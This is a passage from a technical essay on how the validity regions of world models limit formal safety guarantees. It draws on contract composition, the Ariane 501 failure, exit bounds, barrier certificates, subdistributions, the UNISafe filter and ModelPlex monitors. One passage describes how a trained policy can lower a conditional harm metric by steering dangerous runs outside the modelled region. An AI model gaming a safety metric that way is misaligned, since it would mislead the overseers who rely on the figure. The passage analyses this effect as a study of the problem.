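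Braun and colleagues apply composition to simulated test drives, for which engineers assemble models of tyres, sensors and other traffic. Each model's contract assumes that the model is used within its validity domain and guarantees its accuracy there. The combined contract must "refine" the test's contract, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. By the same rule, a tyre model valid down to a friction of 0.3 can replace one valid down to 0.6, as long as it is at least as accurate. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning becomes computationally demanding when the regions involve many variables.

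Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, developed a general theory of composition with funding from ARIA. They treat a component as a machine with a state s. In each step the machine receives an input i, moves to a new state u(s, i), and shows the outside world an observation v(s). A certificate for the machine consists of a condition φ on safe states, an assumption α on inputs and a guarantee γ on observations, such that

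φ(s) ∧ α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i)) and φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s)).

If the machine starts in a safe state and every input meets α, then by induction it remains in safe states and every observation meets γ.

The braking vehicle fits this scheme if the input is the friction during the next step, with α requiring at least 0.6 on a level road. Let φ be the condition that the longest stopping distance the model allows, v²/(1.2g), is less than the remaining distance x. If the vehicle covers a distance d in one step, its deceleration of at least 0.6g reduces v² by at least 1.2gd, and so reduces the stopping distance by at least d. The remaining distance falls by exactly d, so the stopping distance is still smaller and φ still holds. Unlike a precondition on the starting state, α applies at every step, so the certificate doesn't wrongly cover the road that turns to ice after five metres. The theorem proves the condition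 on the vehicle's state and assumes only the condition on the road.

Connecting certified machines requires checking two implications. First, the components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the whole system's inputs, must imply each component's assumption. Second, the components' guarantees must imply the guarantee of the whole system. If both hold, the combined system has a certificate and does not need to be verified from scratch. The method works even when two components rely on each other, because each guarantee follows from the present state and each assumption is needed only to reach the next state.

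Another rule transfers certificates from a coarse model to a detailed one, as with the sound abstractions described earlier. Capucci and Myers extend the framework to nondeterministic machines, Markov decision processes with partial observation, and systems of differential equations. They leave practical implementations to future work.

Checks of this kind could catch conflicts between models from different fields. ARIA's 2024 thesis mentions that a lockdown changes the pattern of demand on the power grid. A demand model based on ordinary years would include the assumption that people travel to work as usual. That assumption does not follow from an epidemic model that includes lockdowns, so the implication between the two would fail and a program would report it. If the demand model omitted the assumption, the program would combine the two models without detecting the conflict.

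### The assumptions behind published guarantees

Li and colleagues studied how researchers state such assumptions. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 that give guarantees for cyber-physical systems, of which 43 are on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from these papers, leaving out any too vague to be false, such as "the environment behaves reasonably". They labelled each assumption by subject, tried to write it as a formula, and recorded which features of a formal language the formula needed.

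Assumptions about models were the most common, with 53.8% of the 637 subject labels (an assumption could have more than one label). The label "model validity", which covers how closely a model matches the real system over a stated operating domain, accounted for 14.3%. So researchers in this field often make the kind of claim that a validity statement would contain. But Li and colleagues found that assumptions are mostly informal and fragmented, and rarely precise enough to test.

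Assumptions about sensing and perception made up only 8.5% of the labels, and they were scarce even behind safety guarantees, where an undetected obstacle can be fatal. A good example is in Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay's 2021 safety proof, which assumes that at most k measurements go missing in any window of m. Assumptions specific to neural networks were even rarer, although many of the systems contained neural networks. Many safety guarantees also applied only from a declared set of starting states, a limitation they share with ARIA's formula.

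The formulas were mostly simple. Variables, arithmetic and basic logic were among the most common features, and a solver can often handle statements built from these. Temporal logic, which can express that a condition must hold throughout a run, made up only 3.0% of the features. The survey is limited because people assigned the labels by hand, with a second check on only 10–20% of them, and because the choice of papers favoured modelling and verification. Li and colleagues also caution that authors may have left assumptions out of their papers for lack of space, and that engineers may document them elsewhere.

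### Ariane 501

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, on flight 501, is a well-known example of a component leaving an undeclared validity region. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

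Part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, although its results had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team resume a countdown after a late hold without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 didn't need the function, but its engineers kept it because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

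The alignment software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large for such conversions, but they protected only four, to limit the load on the computer. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they believed these were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4 the horizontal bias stayed within the limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

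At 36.7 seconds the conversion failed in the backup unit, and about 0.05 seconds later it failed in the active one, which ran identical software. Both units shut down, as their specification required after any such error. The main computer interpreted the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

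In contract terms, the unit relied on an assumption that nobody had attached to it. The project partners had even agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The Inquiry Board criticised the lack of a "declaration of limitation", a statement of the restrictions that result from how engineers built a device. It wanted a declaration for every mission-critical device and believed it would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory. It also recommended that engineers search all flight software for implicit assumptions and include trajectory data in specifications and tests.

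Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blamed the crash on reusing software without a precise specification. In Eiffel, a programming language Meyer designed, routines have explicit preconditions. The conversion routine would have begun by requiring that the horizontal bias not exceed a stated maximum, which Jézéquel and Meyer thought would probably have prevented the crash. Eiffel can check preconditions automatically during tests, which might have exposed the error. It can also check them in flight, although Jézéquel and Meyer conceded that the limits on computing load would probably have ruled this out. Most important to them, a competent review team would have compared every use of the routine with its precondition and found the mismatch.

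Ken Garlington, who wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, disagreed with nearly every step. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997), he pointed out that the engineers had considered an excessive value improbable, so they might never have written the precondition. Reviewers at the supplier didn't have the Ariane 5 trajectory, so they could not have calculated the horizontal bias. The tests also omitted the trajectory, so a precondition would not have raised an alarm during testing. Garlington preferred a realistic test of the whole system, which the Inquiry Board also believed could have detected the failure.

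Garlington also found mistakes in the proposed precondition. It set an upper limit but no lower one, although a large negative number would cause the same failure. The web version of Jézéquel and Meyer's article, which Garlington was criticising, also declared the input as an integer, so the conversion that failed would have happened before the check. The printed version has the correct type. The contract was imperfect even though experts wrote it knowing what had gone wrong, which suggests that engineers writing contracts before a failure are likely to make mistakes too.

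On a page of reactions to the article, Dewar, an advocate of the programming language Ada, commented that almost any extra care in this area would have prevented the crash. Jézéquel replied that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it is necessary to check a component's specification before using it in a new setting.

That weaker claim holds despite Garlington's criticism. If the assumption had been in machine-readable form, a program would have had to prove that the horizontal bias stays within the limit on Ariane 5. Without the trajectory, it could not have done so and would have reported the condition as unproved. The missing data, which went unnoticed in the real project, would then have blocked the proof. But someone would first have had to write the assumption down, and the software could not have done that for the engineers.

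### The objection from what lies outside

The main objection to treating the region as an assumption is that the guarantee disappears where the danger may be greatest. On Ariane 501, the software detected that the number was too large, but the units then shut down, which led to the disaster. In the Inquiry Board's view, they could have kept sending their best estimates. A contract that only assumed a small horizontal bias would have permitted the shutdown, because it permits any behavior once the assumption is false. A designer who wants an easy proof also has a reason to choose a narrow assumption, since every condition added to A removes cases the proof must cover.

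Defenders of contracts reply that every proof about the physical world has assumptions, and that writing them down doesn't create the danger that exists where they don't hold. Explicit assumptions help with auditing and monitoring, and also when a proof passes between organisations. ARIA notes that people who receive a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to their system and not a different one. Ariane 5's builders needed such a reason when they reused a unit from Ariane 4.

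Defenders can also point out that engineers are free to widen A, and that the contract shows how much speed they lose by doing so. With 12 m to stop on a level road, a vehicle whose proof assumes a friction of at least 0.6 may drive at up to 11.8 m/s. If the proof has to cover friction down to 0.2, the limit drops to 6.8 m/s. Where that is too slow, a second contract can offer a weaker guarantee over a wider region. For example, a vehicle that brakes fully from 10 m/s will hit the obstacle at no more than 7.3 m/s if the friction is at least 0.2. This is more useful than no guarantee, but wet ice can have a friction below 0.1, where neither contract applies.

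## The view that a proof must cover what happens outside the region

A safety proof can also cover every run, including those that leave the validity region D, by assuming the worst about what happens after they leave. Suppose D excludes ice, and 5% of a vehicle's braking manoeuvres run onto it. A contract can still guarantee that the other 95% end safely. A worst-case proof has to count every manoeuvre that reaches ice as a collision, so its upper bound on the collision rate can't be below 5%.

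Ariane 5's planned trajectory was certain to take the horizontal bias past its limit. If someone had declared that limit, a worst-case proof could not have bounded the probability of failure below 100%.

### Two ways to assume the worst

The formal definition of a world model already allows for this view, because outside D the function m can return the set of all distributions. Nature, the adversary that picks from the set, can then choose any outcome, including a collision. The claim that the real behaviour lies within the model's set is then true outside D without any evidence, because the set contains every distribution.

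Engineers can also merge everything outside D into one extra state that counts as a failure under the specification. This state is *absorbing*, meaning a run that enters it never leaves.

Both methods usually give the same limit on harm, because nature will move any run that has left D to a harmful state at the next step. They differ when a run leaves D on the last step before the time limit. The absorbing state counts this run as a failure, but with the set of all distributions, nature has no step left in which to move the run to a harmful state. The set of all distributions works unchanged for any specification, while engineers must decide how to score the absorbing state for each new one. However, the absorbing state requires much less computation, since the verifier handles a single state in place of everything outside D.

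The set can be smaller where engineers still know something about what happens outside the region. For example, a level icy road does not speed a vehicle up, so for friction below 0.6 the braking model could return every deceleration from zero upwards. The vehicle could still hit the obstacle, but no faster than the 10 m/s it was travelling at.

### Absorbing states in finite abstractions

Absorbing failure states are common in the verification of systems with continuous states. One standard method, finite abstraction, divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as one state of a smaller model. The points within a cell don't all behave alike, so the smaller model gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving from one cell to another. Such a model is an *interval Markov decision process*, a simple kind of robust Markov decision process.

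Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, built models of this kind for systems with unknown equations. They estimated the equations from noisy measurements using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that returns an estimate and its uncertainty. Their limit on the estimation error holds only on a bounded set X, so X serves as a validity region. They divided X into cells and treated all the space outside it as one additional unsafe, absorbing state.

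This construction treats uncertainty about the learned model as a possible exit from X. Suppose a system has two state variables, and each has a 99% probability that its estimate is accurate enough to rule out a next state outside X. The guaranteed chance of staying in X for that step is then only 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98%, so the upper limit on the probability of exit is 2%. Finally, the verifier sorts the cells into three groups: those from which the system certainly meets the specification, those from which it certainly doesn't, and those for which the intervals are too wide to tell.

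An earlier paper, *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020), gives the reason for making the unsafe state absorbing, which is that the abstraction would otherwise count a run as safe if it left the safe set and came back. A validity region adds another reason, since any return to D that the model predicts from outside its region would be guesswork.

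### The exit bound

A short argument shows how much a model that is accurate only on D can establish about the real world. Suppose the real world and the modelled one agree on D, so that for every state in D and every action they give the same probabilities for the next observation and the next state. Both start in the same state in D under the same policy. Now take any history

s₀, a₀, o₁, s₁, a₁, …, oₙ, sₙ

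in which every state before sₙ lies in D. The probability of this history is a product of two kinds of factor. One is the probability that the policy chooses action aₖ after what has happened so far, which is the same in both worlds because the policy is the same. The other is the probability that the world responds to aₖ in state sₖ with observation oₖ₊₁ and state sₖ₊₁, which is the same because sₖ is in D. The two worlds therefore behave identically up to and including the step that leaves D. After that step they may differ in any way.

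Fix a time limit of N steps. Any real run that comes to harm within the limit either does so before leaving D or leaves D first, so

P_real(harm) ≤ P_real(harm before exit) + P_real(exit).

Both events on the right are decided by the time the run leaves D, so the model gives their probabilities correctly:

P_real(harm) ≤ P_model(harm before exit) + P_model(exit).

If a run reaches a harmful state inside D and later leaves D, this sum counts it twice. Making harmful states absorbing as well prevents the double counting.

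The real probability of harm is also at least P_model(harm before exit), so the gap between the two limits is the probability of exit. Further study of D cannot narrow the gap, because harm may occur in every run that leaves D or in none of them.

The same reasoning works for a model that returns sets of distributions, as long as the real probabilities lie in the model's set at every step inside D. The verifier should then find the highest probability of "harm or exit", treated as a single event, that the sets allow. Suppose they allow either 1% harm and 4% exits, or 3% harm and 1% exits. The tightest limit is 5%. Adding the highest harm rate (3%) to the highest exit rate (4%) gives 7%, which is also valid but needlessly high.

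### What the bound requires

The most demanding condition is that the model must predict exits correctly from inside D. The last step before an exit begins in D, so the accuracy claim has to cover that step. The model must predict how likely the system is to land outside D, but it needn't predict where.

The braking model does not meet this condition. It holds friction constant, so it gives leaving the region a probability of zero, and the exit bound would then limit the probability of a collision to zero as well. But the vehicle still crashes on the road that turns to ice after five metres. The model's validity statement is true throughout that run because it contains no claim about how friction changes along the road.

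To use the exit bound, the engineers would have to add such a claim, for example that a dry road has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming slippery in each metre. The vehicle needs at most 8.5 m to stop, so at most about 0.09% of manoeuvres would leave D, and no more than that would end in a collision. The claim may well be false on a winter night, in which case D also needs a temperature limit.

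The state also has to include everything that affects the next step, including factors such as slope that engineers can easily overlook.

Small errors inside D are tolerable, but they accumulate. If the model's probability for any event is off by at most ε at each step, the errors add at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ to the bound over N steps, as in the formula Dalrymple and colleagues give for an unreliable model.

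The bound is calculated before deployment. It holds even if nobody notices an exit from the region, so the vehicle does not need to be able to measure friction.

### Invariants and barrier certificates

If a verifier can show that the system never leaves D, the bound reduces to the probability of harm inside D, which the model covers fully. The containment proof described earlier shows this when every step from a state in D ends in D, but D often contains states from which the system cannot avoid leaving. Suppose the engineers have surveyed 100 m of road and declared the braking model valid only there. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s with 5 m of surveyed road left is still in D, but it may need 8.5 m to stop.

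The remedy is to find a smaller set inside D that the system never leaves, called an *inductive invariant*. Here, it could contain the states in which the longest stopping distance fits within the remaining surveyed road, and a policy that always brakes in time keeps the vehicle there. The proof is the same induction as for D itself, applied to the smaller set and the given policy. Finding an invariant can be hard, but checking it involves only single steps.

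In a system with random disturbances, exit is usually possible, and the task is to limit its probability. A *stochastic barrier function* does this without simulating any runs. As Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, explain, it is a function B that gives every state a number of at least 0 and every state outside the safe set a number of at least 1. Let η be the highest value of B at any starting state, and let β ≥ 0 be a limit on how much B can be expected to rise in one step from any safe state. If a run stops at the moment it leaves the safe set, the expected value of B after N steps is at most η + βN. Every run that has left has a B of at least 1, so the share of such runs can't exceed the expected value:

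P(exit within N steps) ≤ η + βN.

This limits harm and exit together when the safe set is the harmless part of D. The proof certificate consists of the function B and the two constants, and a checker only needs to confirm the inequalities that define them.

Laurenti and Lahijanian show that barrier functions and finite abstractions both approximate the same exact calculation. It starts at the time limit, where a state scores 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and works backwards one step at a time. At each step, unsafe states keep their score of 1, and each safe state gets the average score of its possible next states. The initial state's final score is the probability that the system leaves the safe set within the time limit.

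They compared the methods on a very simple system, a point that makes ten random moves along a line. The moves have a standard deviation of 0.1, the point starts within 0.25 of the centre, and the safe set extends to a distance of 1. The table converts their results into limits on the probability that the point leaves the safe set.

| Method | Upper limit on the probability of exit |
|---|---|
| Barrier function, polynomial of degree 4 | 17.3% |
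| Barrier function, polynomial of degree 16 | 16.1% |
| Barrier function, neural network | 19.8% |
| Finite abstraction, cells of width 0.1 | 24.9% |
| Finite abstraction, cells of width 0.02 | 2.5% |
| True value | 1.2% |

Barrier functions give poor bounds here because β has to hold for the worst state in the safe set. The simplest choice of B, which is 0 inside the set and 1 outside, gives no guarantee. A point at the edge has a 50% chance of leaving in one move, and the formula adds that 50% for each of the ten moves, even though the point is rarely near the edge.

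Finer cells can bring the abstraction arbitrarily close to the true value, but the number of cells grows rapidly with dimension. A width of 0.02 takes 100 cells in one dimension and 10¹² in six. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) proposes a more general kind of abstraction that gives tighter limits and is easier to compute. Any excess in the limit on exits is added to the limit on harm, so in the example, a real exit rate of 1.2% could enter a safety proof as 16%.

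### How to count the runs that leave

Suppose a verifier finds that 97% of runs end safely inside D, 1% cause harm inside D and 2% leave D. The probability of harm depends on how one counts the runs that leave D.

| Treatment of runs that leave | Calculation | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1 / 100 | 1% |
| Condition on staying inside | 1 / (97 + 1) | 1.02% |
| Count them as harm | (1 + 2) / 100 | at most 3% |

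The model implies only that the real figure lies between 1% and 3%. Ignoring the lost runs gives the lower figure. Conditioning on staying inside the region assumes that the lost runs come to harm at the same rate as the others, which is doubtful because a vehicle on an unmodelled surface may well be in more danger than usual.

The conditional figure has a worse defect if engineers train a policy to lower it. Suppose training produces a policy that steers most of the dangerous runs out of D. A vehicle about to hit the obstacle might swerve onto a gravel verge, where the friction is below 0.6. Of the 1% of runs that used to cause harm inside D, nine in ten now leave first, so 97% end safely, 0.1% cause harm inside D and 2.9% leave. The conditional figure drops from 1.02% to 0.1 / 97.1, or about 0.10%. If the vehicles on the verge crash anyway, the new policy is no safer. This can happen without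 any intention to deceive, because training favours whatever lowers the figure.

Counting exits as harm closes this loophole. The new policy's figure is still 3% (0.1% + 2.9%), and a policy can lower it only by ending more runs safely inside D.

ARIA's certificate formula is a conditional probability too. If engineers extend its precondition from the start of a run to the whole run, they open the same loophole, because the policy can then influence which runs count.

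### Missing probability

A model can also leave the outcome of an exit unspecified. ARIA wanted its modelling language to allow such *partiality*. In a partial probabilistic model, the probabilities can add up to less than 1. A partial model of the example would assign 0.97 to a safe end and 0.01 to harm, and leave the other 0.02 unassigned.

Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli (2020), in *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination*, study partial models as descriptions of computer programs. They define a *subdistribution* on a set X as a function φ that gives each element x a number between 0 and 1, with a total of at most 1. Each subdistribution corresponds to exactly one ordinary distribution on X plus an extra outcome ⋆, which stands for termination and has the probability

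φ(⋆) = 1 − Σ φ(x).

The definition leaves open whether ⋆ is good or bad, so the answer depends on the wording of the specification. If a verifier adds up the probabilities of all harmful outcomes, it gets 0.01, which treats the missing 0.02 as harmless. If it adds up those of all safe outcomes, it gets 0.97, which treats the missing 0.02 as harmful. The model therefore meets the specification "harm has a probability of at most 1%" but fails "a safe end has a probability of at least 99%", even though the two are equivalent in a model without missing probability.

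Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel use nearly the same objects in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a decision theory for agents that are part of the universe they reason about. Their "contributions" are subdistributions, and they work with sets of them. The expected loss is the maximum over the set of

θ(f) = Σ θ(x) f(x),

where θ is a contribution and f(x) is the loss in outcome x. Probability that θ doesn't assign adds nothing to this sum. With a loss of 1 for harm and 0 for a safe end, the expected loss in the example is 0.01. The theory also has an equivalent form with utilities in place of losses, which adds the missing probability to the expected utility in full. A safe end then scores 0.97 + 0.02 = 0.99. The convention is consistent, and it treats missing probability as harmless both times. Kosoy and Appel did not design it for validity regions, and an engineer who used missing probability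 for exits in their formalism would get the figure that ignores lost runs.

The choice of convention matters more under nondeterminism. Suppose the system may follow either a distribution with no exits (99% safe, 1% harm) or the partial one (97% safe, 1% harm, 2% missing). Mio and colleagues define three mathematical structures for combining such options, and they give very different results.

| How the structure treats missing probability | Harm at most | Safe end at least | Harm or missing at most |
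|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it as a separate outcome | 1% | 97% | 3% |
| Drops every option that has any | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| Adds every smaller subdistribution | 1% | 0% | 100% |

The structure in the middle row uses two rules. A free choice between some behaviour and termination equals that behaviour, and a random mixture of some behaviour with termination equals termination, however small the chance of terminating. Together, these rules delete any option with missing probability as long as one complete option remains. If missing probability stands for exits, this removes exactly the behaviour that a worst-case proof has to cover. Mio and colleagues warn that the rule about mixtures doesn't suit every purpose.

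In the bottom row, any set that contains a subdistribution also contains every subdistribution that is nowhere larger. One of these assigns zero probability to everything, so no lower bound on the probability of safety can be above zero. Kosoy and Appel's sets also have this property.

Specification writers can avoid this problem by making exit an explicit outcome with a loss of 1. The example then has no missing probability, and all three structures give a maximum expected loss of 3%. Missing probability can keep its original use, which is to represent computations that never finish. If a language can express an exit only as missing probability, the specification should be a lower bound on the probability of being safe after a fixed number of steps, and the language must keep missing probability as a separate outcome.

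### Learned models and unfamiliar states

A learned world model has no declared region. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) estimates one from the model's uncertainty and treats everything outside it as a failure. Its method, UNISafe, extends the "latent safety filter" that *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) developed for robots that work from camera images.

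The world model in such a filter compresses the images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how each action changes it. A classifier ℓ, which learns from labelled examples, gives z a negative value if it shows a failure such as a spill. The filter then estimates a safety value for each latent state,

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next state after action a. V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible, so a negative V(z) means that it can no longer avoid failure. Because the formula keeps the lowest value, a later recovery does not cancel a failure, just as a run can't return from an absorbing state. When the robot's ordinary policy proposes an action that would bring V too close to zero, the filter substitutes a safer one.

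In tests by Nakamura and colleagues, the filter cut safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation. It also kept a human operator of a real robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. Even in theory, though, the assurance extends only as far as the data used to train the world model and the classifier. In one simulation by Seo and colleagues, the training images never showed a car entering a certain forbidden zone. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside the zone, so a filter based on this model would not detect the danger.

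UNISafe adds a group of separate predictors, five for the robot tasks and ten for the car. It measures how much they disagree about the next latent state, after subtracting the randomness that they all expect. If this disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the step counts as a failure. Formally, UNISafe replaces ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. The filter then avoids unfamiliar steps and also any state from which they are unavoidable. It judges the combination of state and action, because the state that the model predicts after an unfamiliar action often looks perfectly familiar.

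To set ε for a task in which a robot arm pulls a block from a stack, Seo and colleagues held back 100 recorded trajectories from training. For each one, they found the level of disagreement that 95% of its steps stay below, and they took the 96th smallest of these 100 levels as ε. By a standard result on conformal prediction, a new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its steps fall below ε. This limits false alarms on familiar data but not how many unfamiliar steps the filter misses, because a calibration set can include only what has been recorded.

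The threshold ε had a large effect in a car simulation where the true safe set was known. With the calibrated ε, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised ε by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states.

In the simulated block task, the arm had to remove the middle block of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. The training data were 3,000 trajectories, some safe and some unsafe, and the tests used 1,000 random starting positions. LatentSafe is the older filter. SafeOnly learns only from successful runs and treats everything else as unfamiliar.

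| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Neither in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| SafeOnly | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Two further baselines made the learned safety values more pessimistic without identifying which steps were unfamiliar. They failed in 33% and 41% of runs. The variant in the last row had slightly fewer failures than the standard version, but it blocked so many harmless actions that more than a quarter of the runs never achieved their goal.

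The gain was larger on a real robot arm playing Jenga, the game of removing blocks from a tower. The researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down. It fell again in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. In another test on the block task, the robot's policy failed more often with LatentSafe, which does not account for the limits of its model, than with no filter. It failed in 51% of runs with LatentSafe, 44% with no filter and 15% with UNISafe, although another 28% of runs with UNISafe timed out.

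Scoring unfamiliar steps as failures also worked better than only lowering the reward for them. Seo and colleagues trained a policy whose reward fell as the model's uncertainty rose, and it still failed in 63% of runs on the block task. Adding the UNISafe filter to that policy reduced failures to 26%, though a third of runs then ended without a result.

The benefit is greater when the training data cover less. With 1,000 safe trajectories of the simulated car and no others, LatentSafe did no better than chance at telling safe states from unsafe ones (50% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds), while UNISafe reached 84%. After the researchers added 1,000 random trajectories, some of which ended in failure, both filters reached 97%.

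These results support the worst-case view as a design principle, but they don't prove that a system is safe. The exit bound holds only if the model is accurate inside its region and predicts exits correctly. UNISafe's region is an estimate, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even for steps that count as familiar. They claim a statistical guarantee for the threshold but not for the whole system.

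### When exits are common

Critics can object that worst-case treatment leaves no useful guarantee for a system that often leaves its region. If a vehicle has a 2% chance of leaving D in each hour of driving, it has an 87% chance of leaving at least once in 100 hours, so a proof for that period can't bound the probability of harm below 87%. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey, gives the exact condition for staying safe with no time limit, for a wide class of random systems with a bounded safe set. The probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state unless the safe set contains a part that the system never leaves once it enters. If the disturbances have no maximum size, as with the normal distribution, often no such part exists.

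Many exits from the region are also harmless, as with the braking vehicle at a friction of 0.5, yet a worst-case proof counts them all as harm. Seo and colleagues ran into this problem in their car simulation. Driving off the edge of the map was safe but unfamiliar, so the filter would have penalised the car for successfully avoiding the obstacle. They switched off the penalty there, which they could do only because they knew the car's true position and that the area was safe.

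The bound can make behaviour more dangerous if engineers use it as the only training target. Suppose a vehicle can either brake on the road, with a 50% chance of a collision, or swerve onto gravel outside D, where the real chance of harm is 5%. In a worst-case calculation the swerve counts as certain harm, so an optimised policy brakes. The guarantee that the chance of harm is at most 50% is correct, but the vehicle is ten times as likely to cause harm as it would be if it swerved.

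A high limit on harm accurately reflects what the engineers can prove from a model that holds only on D. A contract for the same vehicle would look better only because it excludes runs that leave D. To get a lower limit, the engineers have to change the policy so that it leaves D less often, or learn something about what happens outside D.

Such knowledge can be quite rough. If other evidence shows that at most a fraction h of the runs that leave D come to harm, the exit bound becomes

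P(harm) ≤ P(harm before exit) + h × P(exit).

In the example with 1% harm inside D and 2% exits, an h of 10% lowers the limit from 3% to 1.2%.

A second, coarser model can supply this evidence. In the braking example, a model that covers friction down to 0.2 can be used to prove that no collision within its region exceeds 7.3 m/s, as calculated earlier. Suppose harm now means a collision at more than 7.3 m/s, and that friction is below 0.6 in 2% of manoeuvres and below 0.2 in 0.2% of them. A proof that uses the first model alone can guarantee only that at most 2% of manoeuvres cause harm. Adding the coarser model to cover friction from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers that limit to 0.2%. The coarser model must also correctly predict when conditions will leave its own region, and it must do this on slippery roads, where engineers are likely to have fewer measurements.

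## The view that the region should be checked while the system runs

A worst-case proof depends on an estimate of how often the system leaves its validity region, and engineers have to make that estimate before deployment. Other researchers would rather take measurements during the run whose safety is in question. They think a proof about a model applies to a real vehicle only once someone has checked that the vehicle behaves as the model predicts.

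Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of an engineer who takes a verified model of a bouncing ball, renames the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and proves it again. The proof succeeds, but no actual car is any safer. A better model of a car would help, but any argument that it is good enough seems to need another model, which needs its own justification. Platzer ends this regress by taking measurements from the running system. Engineers do most of the proof in advance, and the measurements supply the part that links the model to the world, which nobody can prove beforehand.

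### How ModelPlex works

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, turned this idea into a method. They regard complete validation of a physical model as unattainable, so they check only whether the model is adequate for the current run. The method has four steps, shown here for the braking vehicle.

It begins with an ordinary safety proof. Let α stand for one round of the model, in which the controller picks an action and the physics then runs until the next decision. Engineers prove

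A → [α*] S,

which means that if the starting state satisfies A, then S is true after every possible run of any number of rounds. The proof uses an inductive invariant J that implies S. For the vehicle, J can be the condition used earlier, that the longest stopping distance the model allows, v²/(1.2g), is less than the remaining distance x.

Engineers then derive a monitor formula from the same model. The logic has a second operator, ⟨α⟩P, which means that P is true after *at least one* run of α. Let v and x be the speed and distance at one measurement, and v⁺ and x⁺ the values at the next. The formula

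⟨α⟩ (v = v⁺ and x = x⁺)

means that the model allows a step from the old values to the new ones. It still refers to the model's differential equations, which would take too long to analyse on board. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, therefore converts it into plain arithmetic and proves the conversion correct. For full braking, and leaving out the clock, the result amounts to

v² − (v⁺)² ≥ 1.2g (x − x⁺).

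The vehicle passes if it has lost at least as much speed as it would have by decelerating at 0.6g over the same distance.

In the third step, a program puts the measured values into the formula while the vehicle is on the road. On a dry surface with a friction of 0.8, a vehicle that brakes from 10 m/s slows to 9.2 m/s in a tenth of a second and covers 0.96 m. The left side is then 15.1 and the right side 11.3, so the check succeeds.

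The last step is to infer from a successful check that the new state is safe. Success means that the model's stopping distance has shrunk by at least the distance covered, so J is still true in the new state, and J implies safety. The same argument applies to the next pair of measurements. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) describe this as the new state inheriting the safety proof.

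The monitor tests the accuracy claim itself for the step that has just taken place, rather than whether the state lies in the validity region D, so it can detect errors whose causes nobody listed. Its formula includes neither friction nor slope. In the earlier example, the braking proof failed on a 20% downhill gradient because the declared conditions omitted slope. The vehicle decelerates at only 3.8 m/s² on that hill, so it fails the monitor's check.

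ModelPlex also checks the controller's decisions before they take effect. In Mitsch and Platzer's main example, a controller adjusts the flow into a water tank and must keep the level below a limit. If there is room for 2 more litres and the controller might not run again for 4 seconds, the model allows an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second, so the monitor rejects a command of 0.8. The controller can be unverified, because the proof covers only the decisions that pass the monitor.

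The formulas assume exact real numbers, which computers can't handle in reasonable time. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) addressed this with a chain of proofs from the model to executable code, and they evaluated the result on commodity robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical model is faithful, which the monitors check while the system runs.

Monitors can also expose a bad model. Platzer's model of the bouncing ball assumes that the ball loses no energy when it hits the ground. Its monitor formula includes the equation

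2g (x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²,

where x is now the ball's height, so any gain in height must match a loss of speed. A real ball violates this because it bounces a little lower each time. Strauss and Mitsch use such monitors before deployment, to measure how well a formal model of driving agrees with a simulation.

### What a failed check takes away

When a check fails, engineers can no longer infer that J holds in the new state from the fact that it held in the old one. The proof about the model is still correct, and the vehicle may not be in danger.

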